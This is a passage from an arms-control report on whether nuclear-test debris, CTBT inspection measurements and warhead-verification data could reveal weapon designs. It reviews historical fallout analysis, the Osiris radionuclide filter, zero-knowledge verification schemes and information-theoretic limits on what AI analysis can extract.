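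China exploded its device on 16 October 1964. Burr (2014) recounts in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* that technical evidence gathered by the US Air Force then showed that the fuel was highly enriched uranium, which startled officials and intelligence experts. The finding overturned an assumption behind several years of forecasts. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, also analysed the test and identified the general type of device, but most of its analysis is still secret.

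However, analysts could not tell from the debris where the uranium had come from. China had an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, but American analysts did not believe that it had been running long enough to supply a bomb. The State Department's intelligence bureau could find no other likely source in China and thought it "difficult to imagine" that the Soviet Union would have supplied the material. By late November, the Defense Intelligence Agency had correctly concluded that the uranium came from Lanzhou. The unexpected discovery that the bomb used uranium was valuable to a government trying to judge how many bombs China could make. It was much less useful for working out how to build one, since American designers had used both uranium and plutonium for almost 20 years.

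### What the British learned from Soviet fallout

The clearest claim that a country improved its own weapons by studying another's debris concerns Britain. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the United States had shared debris from Soviet tests only with the British, because it wanted a second opinion. The samples included debris from the November 1955 test, the first Soviet test to use the same basic principle as the American hydrogen bomb. British scientists told Bethe in 1960 that they had looked at this debris and "that gave them the idea".

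If this is correct, the analysts got an idea from debris for a weapon they had not yet built, which goes further than the American findings of 1949 and 1964. But the only evidence is one man's recollection in 1989 of what others had told him 29 years earlier, and Hirsch and Mathews cite no British document or witness to support it.

Even on Bethe's account, the British started from a strong position. They had tested a fission bomb in 1952 and decided to build a hydrogen bomb in 1954. They had physicists who could recognise an important clue and laboratories that could turn it into a device. They still didn't explode a successful hydrogen bomb until November 1957, two years after the Soviet test. The debris may have shown them which principle to pursue, but they had to design the bomb themselves.

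Bethe's remarks about other countries make the value of fallout harder to judge. He said the French collected debris less effectively and got no samples from the United States, which might help explain why they took eight years to get from a first fission test to a hydrogen bomb. But China took less than three years, a success Bethe called "a puzzle to which I have no solution".

### The dispute over the 1952 American test

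On 1 November 1952, the United States exploded its first full-scale thermonuclear device, code-named Mike, on a Pacific atoll. The Soviet Union tested a bomb based on the same principle three years later. Hirsch and Mathews argued that the secret had leaked through Mike's fallout, although the popular explanation for the Soviet Union's speed was that Fuchs had given it away.

Hirsch and Mathews base their case against the spying explanation on a secret history that Bethe wrote in 1952, which the US government partly declassified at their request. Fuchs had left Los Alamos in 1946 and knew only an early concept for the hydrogen bomb. American calculations in 1950 showed that this concept would not work, so anyone who followed it would have wasted a lot of effort. Bethe wrote that the successful design came from "a series of accidents" and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if Soviet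 scientists had taken a similar course. Hirsch and Mathews therefore looked for another way the idea could have reached Moscow.

Bethe told them that the debris could "definitely" have helped a competent group to recognise the main principle. Others had worried about this at the time. Bush urged the secretary of state to postpone the test and later testified that he was sure it had helped the Russians. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, said that he and his colleagues had expected the Soviets to "get a lot of information out of it". Herbert York, a former head of the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought the Soviet bomb would very probably have come much later without the American test. American scientists also published some of their findings about the debris in open journals.

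All these witnesses were American, and they were describing what Soviet scientists could have done. Bethe admitted that he could not prove it, and Hirsch and Mathews acknowledged that they did not know whether the Soviets had used the information. Even without debris, the size of the explosion was a clue that a better kind of bomb was possible.

Other Los Alamos veterans disagreed with Bethe. Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed* reported that Carson Mark, who had succeeded Bethe as head of the laboratory's theoretical work, doubted that the Soviets could have deduced Mike's construction from its debris. Teller and others believed that Andrei Sakharov, the leading Soviet designer, could have invented the bomb without help.

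Soviet participants rejected the idea that their work was derivative. In a lecture summarised in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Soviet scientists speak out*, Yuli Khariton, the longtime scientific head of the Soviet weapons centre, and Yuri Smirnov disputed Western claims about the Soviet hydrogen bomb. In 1991, a Russian physics journal had printed a translation of Hirsch and Mathews to provoke a reply from the weapons designers. Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov (1996) replied in the journal with *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb*. Lev Feoktistov, another member of the programme, recalled that the decisive ideas came suddenly, with no agreement afterwards about who had thought of them.

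Sakharov's memoirs show that the Soviets tried to learn from the Mike test. He and a colleague gathered fresh snow afterwards to look for traces of the explosion, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the prepared sample down the drain.

The participants had an interest in defending their originality, so documents from the time carry more weight. *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands*, a secret report by Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues (1955), presented what they called the "first systematic study" of the American bombs, covering the tests of 1954. Soviet scientists had collected only small amounts of debris from the 1952 explosion, and not until March 1953. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet nuclear project, was clearly interested in fallout, but his laboratory's main effort came too late to explain the origin of the idea of a two-stage bomb. Wellerstein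 and Geist found the first Soviet record of such a bomb in a memorandum of January 1954, before that year's American tests began.

The dates do not rule out some help from debris. The memorandum describes an early version, which Soviet designers developed further during 1954, and a small sample from 1952 could still have given someone a hint. But Wellerstein and Geist also report that, even after Soviet scientists had their own two-stage design, they were unsure whether American bombs worked the same way. That would be strange if they had got the principle from American debris.

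Wellerstein and Geist offer a more ordinary explanation for the speed of the Soviet work. Efforts to improve the device tested in 1953, which American experts had wrongly considered a dead end, probably led its designers to the next idea. This weakens the argument that only a leak or a remarkable coincidence could explain their success. Bethe later credited Sakharov's ideas as the basis of both Soviet bombs, according to a summary of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990).

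Soviet scientists therefore probably reached the principle without help from Mike's fallout. Hirsch and Mathews may still be right that the fallout contained the clue. The British case, if Bethe remembered it correctly, suggests that a well-prepared group could find the clue.

### From clues to a design

In all these cases, the analysts worked for states that already had nuclear weapons programmes, and most of those states had exploded a bomb. The analysts could compare the debris with samples from their own tests or with designs they had studied, so they could recognise things that would have meant little to a newcomer. They learned what a rival's bomb was made of, roughly what kind of bomb it was, and perhaps in one case the principle behind it. No country is publicly known to have obtained a complete, workable design from debris, or to have started a weapons programme with one.

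The public record is incomplete, though, and a state that had copied a weapon this way would have had good reason to hide it. American secrecy is also some evidence that debris analysis can be revealing. More than 60 years after Bethe's panel examined the 1953 fallout, the US government was still withholding the panel's full conclusions. It may have been protecting its methods or facts about its own weapons, but it evidently thought releasing the full analysis could do harm.

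These successes depended on particles from open-air explosions, often collected by aircraft within days. If a state returned to atmospheric testing, rivals with good laboratories could learn a lot about its devices. They could learn far less from the faint xenon that reaches a monitoring station weeks after an underground test.

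## How inspections keep design information out

International inspectors at a suspected test site could get much closer to fresh debris than any monitoring station. If an underground explosion had leaked, they might find radioactive particles in the soil within a few weeks. The same soil might hold debris from the country's earlier tests, or traces of other secret nuclear work. A good debris sample can show what a bomb was made of, so the governments that negotiated the CTBT had to decide how much the inspectors could measure.

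### The treaty's limits on measurement

The limits are in the treaty's Protocol, which sets out detailed procedures. In the text published by the CTBTO (2023), paragraph 89 gives an inspected state the right to prevent disclosure of confidential information unrelated to the inspection's purpose. Paragraph 89(b) lets the state restrict radiation measurements to "determining the presence or absence" of the relevant types and energies of radiation. Paragraph 89(c) allows similar restrictions on taking and analysing samples.

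This wording is good evidence that governments thought inspectors' instruments could reveal secrets. They may not have had only weapon design in mind, since confidential information could also include the work of a nearby military base, for example. Caffrey, Krebs and Wharton (2019), who developed a later instrument for these inspections, are more specific. They write in *Osiris Validation & Verification Report* that inspectors might encounter "proliferation-sensitive radionuclide information", which presumably means radioactive traces that could help someone else build a weapon.

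An inspected state can also cover equipment and declare restricted sites of up to four square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total, within an inspection area of at most 1,000 square kilometres. Inspectors generally can't enter buildings during the first 25 days. On their first flight over the area, they may carry only binoculars, location-finding equipment and cameras, and they need the state's agreement to use a gamma-ray detector on any later flight. The state makes the final decision on access, but if it refuses, it must make every reasonable effort to give the inspectors what they need in another way. According to the US government's analysis of the treaty, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a state may in exceptional cases need to keep inspectors out of certain areas altogether.

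The rules on samples are similarly strict. Inspectors must analyse them on the spot whenever possible. If they can show that they need outside analysis, at least two approved laboratories do it, and the inspected state can keep part of every sample and ask for the leftovers back. The CTBTO then sends the relevant results, with details of the methods, to all the treaty's members. Any secret in those results would therefore reach every member government, not just the one that requested the inspection.

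The Protocol doesn't list the relevant radionuclides. According to Caffrey and colleagues, a CTBTO committee called Working Group B later agreed to restrict gamma-ray measurements to 17 of them, all of which can settle on the ground as particles. They include iodine-131, caesium-137, barium-140 and zirconium-95. Uranium and plutonium are not on the list, so an inspector would see evidence that atoms had split without seeing the leftover fuel.

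The 17 radionuclides still provide some information about their source, which inspectors need. Reactors produce most of the same substances as bombs, so inspectors use the proportions to tell the two sources apart. A nuclear explosion makes essentially no caesium-134, whereas material from the Chernobyl reactor accident contained half as much caesium-134 as caesium-137, measured by radioactivity. Other proportions help to establish when the atoms split. The list limits inspectors to the information governments agreed they need, which is more than whether a nuclear explosion took place.

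### Two ways to restrict a detector

Each radionuclide gives off gamma rays at its own set of energies. A detector counts the rays at each energy and produces a graph called a spectrum, with a peak for each strong emission. Detectors made of very pure germanium separate the peaks so finely that an analyst can identify many radionuclides in one soil sample. This makes them the best instruments for an inspection, but also the most likely to pick up something the inspected state wants to hide.

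*Initial Recommendations for Restricting Gamma-Ray Spectrometry Measurements of Radionuclides for On-Site Inspections* (Kreek, Buckley and Wild, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 1998) compared two solutions. The detector could record and analyse the whole spectrum but report only the agreed radionuclides, or it could collect only certain energy ranges, so that the rest of the spectrum was never recorded.

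Restricting the measurement itself could be safer, because nobody can leak data that the detector never collected. In *Scenarios and Spectra Set for CTBT OSI Information Barrier Testing*, Warren and Milbrath (2017) say that some countries have argued for this approach, which Warren and Milbrath consider less likely to work.

A single peak is often ambiguous. A gamma ray with an energy of about 80 kiloelectronvolts (keV) could come from cerium-144, which is on the inspectors' list, or from barium-133, an industrial source that is not. Cerium-144 also emits at 133.5 and 696.5 keV, and barium-133 at 302.8 and 355.9 keV. An analyst with the whole spectrum can look for those other peaks, but a detector limited to a narrow range around 80 keV can't pick them up. Adding more ranges would help, but the best ones to add would depend on the background radiation at each site. The software also needs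 data from either side of a peak to measure it properly.

Mistakes could be serious, because a government might be accused of breaking the treaty based on the result. Kreek and colleagues wrote that there could be "no room for doubt" about the conclusions, and they thought full measurement with limited reporting was "much more defensible". The equipment for this approach was also easier to build. Livermore had already made a portable detector for US customs officers that named the radionuclides it found without displaying or saving the spectrum.

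Full measurement temporarily puts sensitive data inside the instrument, so the inspected state has to trust the instrument. Kreek and colleagues proposed a "transparent black-box", a computer that would collect more data than the inspected state would accept but could release only what both sides had agreed on. It would start from a read-only disc, have no permanent storage, and run only the analysis program. When the analysis ended, the program would erase the data and leave only a printed report. Both sides would inspect and seal the machine.

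They saw no need for such a barrier when inspectors measure xenon. The equipment separates the gas from the rest of the sample before counting its radiation, so there is probably nothing else to hide.

### What Osiris shows an inspector

Osiris is a working system that takes a full measurement but reports only part of the result. Idaho National Laboratory developed it with help from Livermore and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. It consists of a germanium detector and a rugged laptop. An inspector can stand the detector on a tripod to measure the ground directly, or use it to analyse a soil sample.

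The inspector first calibrates the detector, usually with a weak radioactive source. Caesium-137 has its main peak at 661.7 keV and iodine-132 has one at 667.7 keV, so a calibration error of 0.9 per cent would make one look like the other. In tests, Osiris reached an accuracy of 0.012 per cent in 100 seconds. Even during calibration, the screen shows only the source's expected peaks, because the surroundings might be giving off sensitive signals.

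During the measurement, the software receives the whole spectrum. It finds the peaks, separates any that overlap, and looks up which radionuclides produced them. Caffrey and colleagues give the example of caesium-137, iodine-132 and antimony-125. The antimony and iodine peaks overlap, so the software has to measure the antimony to get the iodine right. But antimony-125 isn't on the list of 17, so the filter blocks its result and passes only the other two to the screen.

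The software shows the inspector a row of bars for the 17 radionuclides and updates the bars every ten seconds. Clicking on a radionuclide brings up more detail, such as how much of it the detector has found. The software also shows readings for three natural radionuclides. Without them, an inspector at a clean site could not tell whether the detector had found nothing or was broken.

Osiris encrypts each spectrum and stores it on the laptop, whereas the machine that Kreek and colleagues proposed was meant to keep only the printed report. The decryption key stays on another computer that should not travel to the inspection site. The manufacturer also modified the detector's own memory so that it erases itself when someone unplugs the cable. Keeping the encrypted spectra could help settle a dispute about a result, but it means that a complete record still exists, and governments would have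 to agree on who holds the key.

### Tests and field exercises

Earlier attempts at a filter had not gone well. The CTBTO held its first large inspection exercise in Kazakhstan in 2008, using handheld detectors with a setting that limited the radionuclides they could identify. Warren and Milbrath report that these detectors misidentified caesium-137 as iodine-132. This error could make harmless contamination look like evidence of a recent test, because old fallout has left caesium-137 in soil around the world, while iodine-132 disappears within weeks of an explosion. Part of the problem was that the list of permitted radionuclides left out common natural and calibration sources, which made correct identification harder.

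Developers can't easily test a filter on data from real explosions. Most countries had stopped testing in the atmosphere before anyone invented germanium detectors, and Caffrey and colleagues know of no high-resolution spectra from nuclear tests. Livermore and Pacific Northwest therefore simulated them. Warren and Milbrath describe eight scenarios: four underground nuclear explosions that leaked in different ways, and four with innocent explanations (an old test site, a site that reprocesses reactor fuel, and accidents like those at Chernobyl and Fukushima). In the Pacific Northwest simulations, the signal ranges from a thousandth of the soil's natural background to a thousand times as much.

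Osiris analysed 100 simulated spectra and correctly identified the relevant radionuclides at least 95 per cent of the time, judged against an expert's analysis. In Nevada in 2017, the developers also tested it on real radioactive material. They placed a weak source under the detectors at two contaminated spots on the old test site, one with 15 times as much background radiation as the other. Osiris found the two expected radionuclides at both spots.

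Most of these tests measured accuracy, and the published checks on secrecy are simpler. In 2018, for example, the developers confirmed that ordinary analysis programs could not read the encrypted spectra and that the correct key could decrypt them. American laboratories ran the tests, and a state worried about its secrets would want to examine the equipment for itself.

An Osiris detector took part in the CTBTO's second large exercise, in Jordan in 2014. More than 200 experts spent about five weeks there, with 150 tonnes of equipment. Lassina Zerbo, who then led the CTBTO, said they had shown that it was "absolutely hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion from us", according to IPS's *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014). This bold claim was about detection, not secrecy. Caffrey and colleagues write, apparently at second hand, that the detector performed well. But they replaced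 that model in 2016 over data security concerns and finished the encryption software only in 2018, so the exercise did not test the complete barrier.

The third exercise was the rehearsal in Namibia, which the CTBTO (2025) scheduled for 10 October to 20 November 2026. Participants set up a base in the coastal town of Swakopmund, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) reports that they searched about 900 square kilometres for the planted evidence. Training in 2024 had confirmed that the radiation detectors and sampling kits were ready for use, according to *OSI Radionuclide Techniques readiness to support the On-Site Inspection Team Functionality* by Nadalut, Fiserova and colleagues.

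Such an exercise can show whether inspectors can do their job under the treaty's restrictions and negotiate access with people trying to protect something. But Namibia has no nuclear weapons, so the participants who played the inspected state had only imaginary secrets to protect. The exercise could not show whether a nuclear-armed state would trust the equipment near debris from its own weapons.

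Machine learning is starting to appear in this work. *CTBTO Developing An On-Site Inspection System Using Machine Learning* (Mitsyk, 2025) describes a program from MEPhI, a Russian nuclear university, that identifies radionuclides in a gamma-ray spectrum and estimates when they formed. It uses simulated spectra of four radionuclides, all on the permitted list. A program like this could run behind a filter such as the one in Osiris. Better analysis would make the permitted results more accurate, but it wouldn't expand what the inspector can see.

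### Warheads awaiting dismantlement

Inspectors who checked the dismantling of nuclear warheads would face a harder problem because an intact warhead, unlike debris, still has its layout, and its radiation depends on both the materials and their arrangement. In 1989, American and Soviet scientists measured the gamma rays from a nuclear-armed cruise missile on a Soviet warship in the Black Sea. Fetter and colleagues reported in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (1990) that a portable germanium detector was enough to show that the warhead contained both uranium and plutonium.

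American and Russian arms treaties have mostly avoided this difficulty by limiting missiles, bombers and deployed warheads, which inspectors could count without looking inside. A dismantlement treaty would be harder to verify, because inspectors would want to confirm that the object going into the workshop was a real warhead, while the host country would want them to learn nothing else about it.

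American laboratories worked on this problem for several years and demonstrated equipment to Russian specialists. Warren and Milbrath point out that the measurement is in some ways easier than one at a test site, because the detector is close to its target, only has to examine one element, and has a steady background. But the detector is also directly exposed to the secret design information.

In an attribute check, the two sides agree on a few broad properties, such as containing at least a minimum amount of weapons-grade plutonium. A computer behind an information barrier measures these properties and switches on a green or red light. Because the properties are broad, a green light reveals little about the design, but it is also fairly weak evidence. It shows that the object contains the right kind of material, not that it is a warhead.

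In template comparison, the equipment records the radiation pattern of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, then compares other warheads of the same type with it. A match is much stronger evidence than a passed attribute check. But the template is a detailed record of a secret object, so someone has to keep it safe for as long as the inspections last. Inspectors also have to be confident that the first warhead was real. They could take it from a randomly chosen deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to put fakes on missiles it relies on for defence.

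In both cases, electronic equipment has to handle the secret, and both sides have to trust it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggested a way to avoid this in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything more.

A game with marbles shows how this can work. Alice has two closed cups with 30 marbles in each, and she wants to convince Bob that the numbers are equal without telling him what they are. She secretly puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in both. He finds 100 in each, so he knows that the cups matched, but not whether they held 30 marbles or 60.

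Suppose that Alice is cheating, and the cups hold 30 and 35. She can prepare buckets of 70 and 65 and hope that Bob pairs them as she needs. She has a one in two chance of success. If they play n times with fresh choices, her chance of never being caught is

(1/2)^n

which is less than one in a thousand after ten rounds. When Bob does catch her, he finds 105 marbles in one bucket and 95 in the other, which tells him how far apart the cups were. The method therefore protects the secret fully only if the host is honest, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

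For a warhead, neutrons take the place of marbles. A source sends them through the object, and a set of detectors on the far side counts those that arrive. Before the inspection, the host preloads each detector with the difference between an agreed total, N, and the count that it expects from a genuine warhead, x. If the object matches, the final reading is

(N − x) + x = N

at every detector. The result looks the same as it would for any other matching pair of objects, so it contains no picture of the warhead. Inspectors choose at random which detectors to use with which object, just as Bob chooses the buckets.

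Random variation in the counts could in principle reveal something about the design, but not if the preload varies in the same way. In this type of counting, the variance (a measure of the spread) equals the average, so the variances of the preload and the new counts add up to N, whatever x was. The proposed detectors contain tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. Inspectors can read the detectors without electronics, so there is no computer that might store the secret.

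The 2014 study used computer simulations. Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and d'Errico then built a small version, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They used arrangements of metal cubes in place of warheads and could tell when two arrangements differed.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed another method, which uses high-energy light that particular isotopes absorb. After passing through the warhead, the light strikes a foil whose composition only the host knows. Inspectors can compare the combined signal from one warhead with that from another, but can't separate the warhead's effect from the foil's. In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2018), Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian used the method to distinguish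 a mock warhead containing depleted uranium from an imitation that used lead. Neither experiment involved a real weapon, and real ones are far more complicated than metal cubes or plates.

### The Chinese neural network

In 2025, researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy published a scheme that combines a zero-knowledge procedure with a neural network, a type of machine-learning program. According to the *South China Morning Post*, they trained the network on millions of simulated objects. Some contained weapons-grade uranium, and others were imitations that used lead or less enriched uranium. The network learned to distinguish the two by the pattern of neutrons that reached the detectors.

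The main protection for the design is a wall of polyethylene, a common plastic, with 400 holes in it, placed between the object and the detectors. Polyethylene slows and scatters neutrons, so the wall disguises the object's shape before the detectors record anything, but it lets through enough of the signal for the network to determine whether the object is real. The inspectors and the host would repeat the test in random arrangements, as in the marble game.

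The network is supposed to learn as little as possible about the object it is checking, but the evidence that this works is still thin. The researchers said they could not release the data because warhead designs are secret, so outsiders can't check how closely the simulated objects resemble real ones. Programs that do well on simulated data often do worse on real measurements.

The Chinese system's secrecy is also harder to confirm than that of the preloaded detectors. A short calculation shows that a matching object leaves no trace of x with those detectors, but someone would have to establish how much design information gets through the wall in the Chinese system. If the developers later trained the network on real warheads, it might also retain some details of them. The host would then want to keep the network secret, while the inspectors would want to examine it before trusting its answers.

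### Where physics protects the design and where a barrier does

When people say that verification data contain no design information, they usually mean the records that inspectors or monitoring agencies receive. For some measurements, the raw signal contains none either. For others, the raw signal contains sensitive information, and only a barrier keeps it out of the records.

| Measurement | Design information in the raw signal | What keeps it from the recipient |
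|---|---|---|
| Seismic record from another country | Very little, if any | Loss of detail in the rock |
| Xenon that inspectors collect | Probably little | Separation of the gas from the rest of the sample |
| Gamma-ray spectrum of debris at a test site | Possibly a good deal | A filter that passes 17 radionuclides |
| Radiation from an intact warhead | Yes | An information barrier that gives a yes or no |
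| Zero-knowledge comparison of two warheads | None in the final reading, if they match | Preloading by the host before the measurement |

Better software can't restore detail that the ground removed before the wave reached a seismometer. But detail hidden by a filter may be recoverable, because the complete spectrum existed inside the instrument and may still exist as an encrypted file. Protecting it depends on the equipment working as intended and on people keeping the key safe.

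Zero-knowledge methods are somewhere in between. They use physics to hide design information and leave no full record to steal or reanalyse later. But the host still has to prepare the detectors correctly and keep the preloaded values secret, since anyone with both those values and the final reading could work out the count from the warhead.

An analyst in 2036 who obtained only the results displayed by Osiris would have the amounts of 17 radionuclides and a few natural ones, while an analyst with the decrypted spectra would have everything the germanium detector recorded at the site. Some verification data therefore do hold design information, although the data inspectors could take home may not. The most worrying archive does not exist yet, because nobody has carried out a real CTBT inspection or used these methods to verify warheads under a treaty.

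## What AI can and cannot extract from the data

Software in 2036 will be much better than today's, but it will still have to work with what the records contain. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes this limit precise and is the main reason for thinking that no amount of AI could get a weapon design out of monitoring data. The dispute is about whether the theorem's conditions hold, because an AI program also brings in knowledge that didn't come from the explosion.

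### The data processing inequality

Let X be the design of the device, Y the record that the instruments make of the explosion, and Z the result of analysing that record. Z could be a yield estimate, a label such as "earthquake", or a program's best guess at the design. The design influences the record, and the analysis uses nothing but the record, so the three form a chain:

X → Y → Z

For any such chain, the inequality states that

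I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The letter I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. I(X;Y) is how much the record reveals about the design, and I(X;Z) is how much the analyst's result reveals about it. The sign ≤ means that the result cannot reveal more about the design than the record does.

The unit is the bit, and one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. The exact definition is

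I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X), the entropy, is the uncertainty about the design before anyone sees the record, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. For N equally likely designs, H(X) is log2(N).

*On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) contains a short proof. An analyst who learns both the record and the result ends up knowing the same amount whichever comes first, so

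I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". Someone who has the record learns nothing more about the design from an analysis of it, so I(X;Z|Y) is zero. Mutual information is never negative, so I(X;Y|Z) is at least zero. I(X;Y) is therefore at least as large as I(X;Z), and the two are equal only if the analysis keeps all the information in the record about the design.

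The proof doesn't depend on how the analysis works. According to *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, the limit applies to fixed procedures and, in an appropriate sense, to randomised ones, so it covers a neural network as well as a calculation by hand. Renaming the possible outcomes leaves the information unchanged, and merging some of them can only reduce it. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) states that "No amount of processing is a substitute for having sufficient, salient data." It adds an important condition, that the inequality holds "in the absence of additional information sources".

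### A toy case with 1,024 designs

Suppose a device could have any of 1,024 equally likely designs. Identifying the right one takes 10 bits of information, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. Suppose also that the designs fall into eight yield classes of 128 each, and that the record shows only the class. The record then provides 3 bits, because 8 is 2 to the power of 3. Even a perfect analyst would still lack 7 bits and have a one in 128 chance of guessing the design, up from one in 1,024.

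A poor program might only be able to tell whether the yield was in the upper four classes or the lower four. That is 1 bit, and it leaves 512 designs. A better program could extract 3 bits, but no program could extract more. Monitoring software improves by extracting more of the information already in the data. Hoggard's statistical model, for example, identified old American explosions more reliably than earlier methods by using evidence in the recordings that those methods had not used.

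Noise reduces the maximum amount of information the record can provide. If the record indicates the right class only 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise any of the other seven at random, it provides about 1.7 bits instead of 3.

Real designs don't fall into equal classes, and mutual information, as an average, can hide the differences between them. If one of the 1,024 designs had a yield that no other could reach, a record of that yield would identify it completely, even though the average would hardly change. An unusual device could therefore be easier to identify than an ordinary one. In practice, even the unusually large yield of North Korea's largest test did not settle the general type of weapon. Thorne Lay, a seismologist who worked on the yield estimates by Voytan and colleagues, said that about 250 kilotons could plausibly come from a modest fusion device or from a boosted fission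 bomb, which uses a little fusion to increase its yield. His comment appears in the American Geophysical Union press release *2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests* (2019).

The toy case also makes the analyst's task far too easy, because it provides a complete list of designs. Ten bits are enough to identify a position on that list but too few to describe a design, since even two letters of text commonly take 16 bits to store. Without the list, an analyst would learn from the record only that the device belonged to, say, the sixth yield class. The design details are in the list, and whoever wrote it had to get them from a source other than the record.

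### What more stations add

The Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of the US Congress, examined seismic yield estimates in 1988. It reported that magnitudes from individual stations typically had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 units, partly because structures in the Earth focus or scatter the waves. Correcting for each station's known peculiarities reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.15.

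Averaging also helps. If n stations make independent errors of 0.3 units, the error of their average is

0.3 / √n

A dense network can measure how strongly the ground shook much better than a single station can. With 100 stations, the error in magnitude falls from 0.3 to 0.03. On the Semipalatinsk relation between magnitude and yield, this reduces the error in yield from a factor of about 2.5 to about 10 per cent.

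But the formula works only for independent errors. A deeper explosion produces weaker waves, so an analyst who has the depth wrong will make the same mistake with the records from every station. On the relation that Zhang and Wen proposed, moving the 2017 test from 450 to 800 metres would lower the expected magnitude by about 0.2 everywhere. With a shared error of that size, the total becomes

√(0.3²/n + 0.2²)

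| Stations | Independent error after averaging | Shared error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.2 | 0.361 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.2 | 0.221 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.2 | 0.202 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.2 | 0.200 |

The first hundred stations nearly halve the total error, and the next 9,900 hardly change it. The shape of the waves contains some information about depth, which a good program could use to reduce the shared error somewhat, though often not enough to determine both depth and yield.

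Combining different types of seismic wave can also improve a yield estimate, because their errors are partly independent. At the Nevada test site, the best single type gave yields to within a factor of 1.45, at 95 per cent confidence. Combining three types reduced this to 1.33. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the same method to do less well at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, with a factor of 1.5 to 1.6, because nobody had calibrated the method there with explosions of known yield. It thought calibration with a few such explosions could reduce the factor to about 1.3, an improvement that further averaging could not achieve.

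But the case for worrying about dense networks is that many faint clues might add up, and that doesn't depend on yield. If each of 1,000 records contained an independent hundredth of a bit about the design, together they would supply the 10 bits needed in the toy case, and a program could plausibly find clues too faint for a person to see.

The difficulty is that the clues all come from the same place. Every seismic station records waves from one ball of broken rock pushing on the rock around it. If S is the motion at the edge of that ball, the chain is

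X → S → (Y1, Y2, …, Yn)

and the inequality applies to all the records at once:

I(X; Y1, …, Yn) ≤ I(X;S)

Seismic records can't contain more information about the design than the motion of the rock did, however many stations there are. If only eight kinds of motion were possible, a million seismometers would still provide at most 3 bits. Nobody has measured how much information about the design the motion contains, but the chemical explosion of 1993, which looked so much like a nuclear test from a distance, suggests that it contains little.

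Current work on dense seismic networks has other aims. Kharita and Denolle (2025), in *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination*, trained and compared programs to sort events into earthquakes, explosions, surface events and noise, using about 200,000 recordings of more than 70,000 events in the US Pacific Northwest. Neural networks that were given each recording as an image of how its frequencies change over time performed best. A choice among four labels can convey at most 2 bits of information, and none of these labels distinguishes one explosive device from another.

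### What a new kind of sensor adds

Satellite radar can help estimate an explosion's depth, which the seismometers left uncertain. In *The rise, collapse, and compaction of Mt. Mantap*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2018) compared radar images taken by a German satellite before and after North Korea's 2017 test. Parts of the mountain had moved sideways by up to 3.5 metres, while the ground near the top had sunk by about half a metre. The underground source that best explained this movement was 450 metres below the summit, give or take 100 metres.

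The radar thus provided a depth estimate that was independent of the seismic waves. This reduced one source of error in the yield but left the others. With the explosion's seismic strength fixed at its best estimate, the remaining uncertainty about depth gave a yield of 171 to 209 kilotons. When Wang and colleagues instead fixed the depth at 450 metres and allowed for uncertainty in the seismic strength, the range was 120 to 304 kilotons.

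The estimated depth may also be too shallow, because most of the ground movement happens above an explosion. The position of the tunnel entrance suggests that the device was about 150 metres deeper. A later study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *Joint Inversion of Regional Waveform, First-Motion Polarity, and Synthetic Aperture Radar*, combined radar and seismic data with a more realistic model of the mountain's layers. This improved the location and depth estimates for two North Korean tests and made them easier to identify as explosions.

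All this information concerns where the explosion happened, how strong it was and what it did to the mountain. In the toy case, it could divide the designs into finer yield classes, but it couldn't distinguish two designs with the same yield. A sensor that collects debris is different because its evidence doesn't depend on the motion of the rock. For anyone concerned about design information, the type of instrument therefore matters much more than the number.

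Sometimes one outside fact would improve yield estimates more than any sensor could. Steven Gibbons, a geophysicist at NORSAR who did not take part in the yield study, told AGU that its ratios between the yields of the North Korean tests were quite accurate. If North Korea revealed the yield of one test, seismologists could calculate the others. The study's range for the 2017 test was 148 to 328 kilotons, and Gibbons doubted that anyone could narrow it much "without additional information".

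### Hidden information and lost information

Mutual information describes what an analyst with unlimited computing power could learn from data, but real analysts have limited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's standard theory of information, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but an analyst who can't decrypt them learns almost nothing about those plans.

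Xu and colleagues therefore proposed a measure of usable information. With the letters used here, it is

I_V(Y → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|Y)

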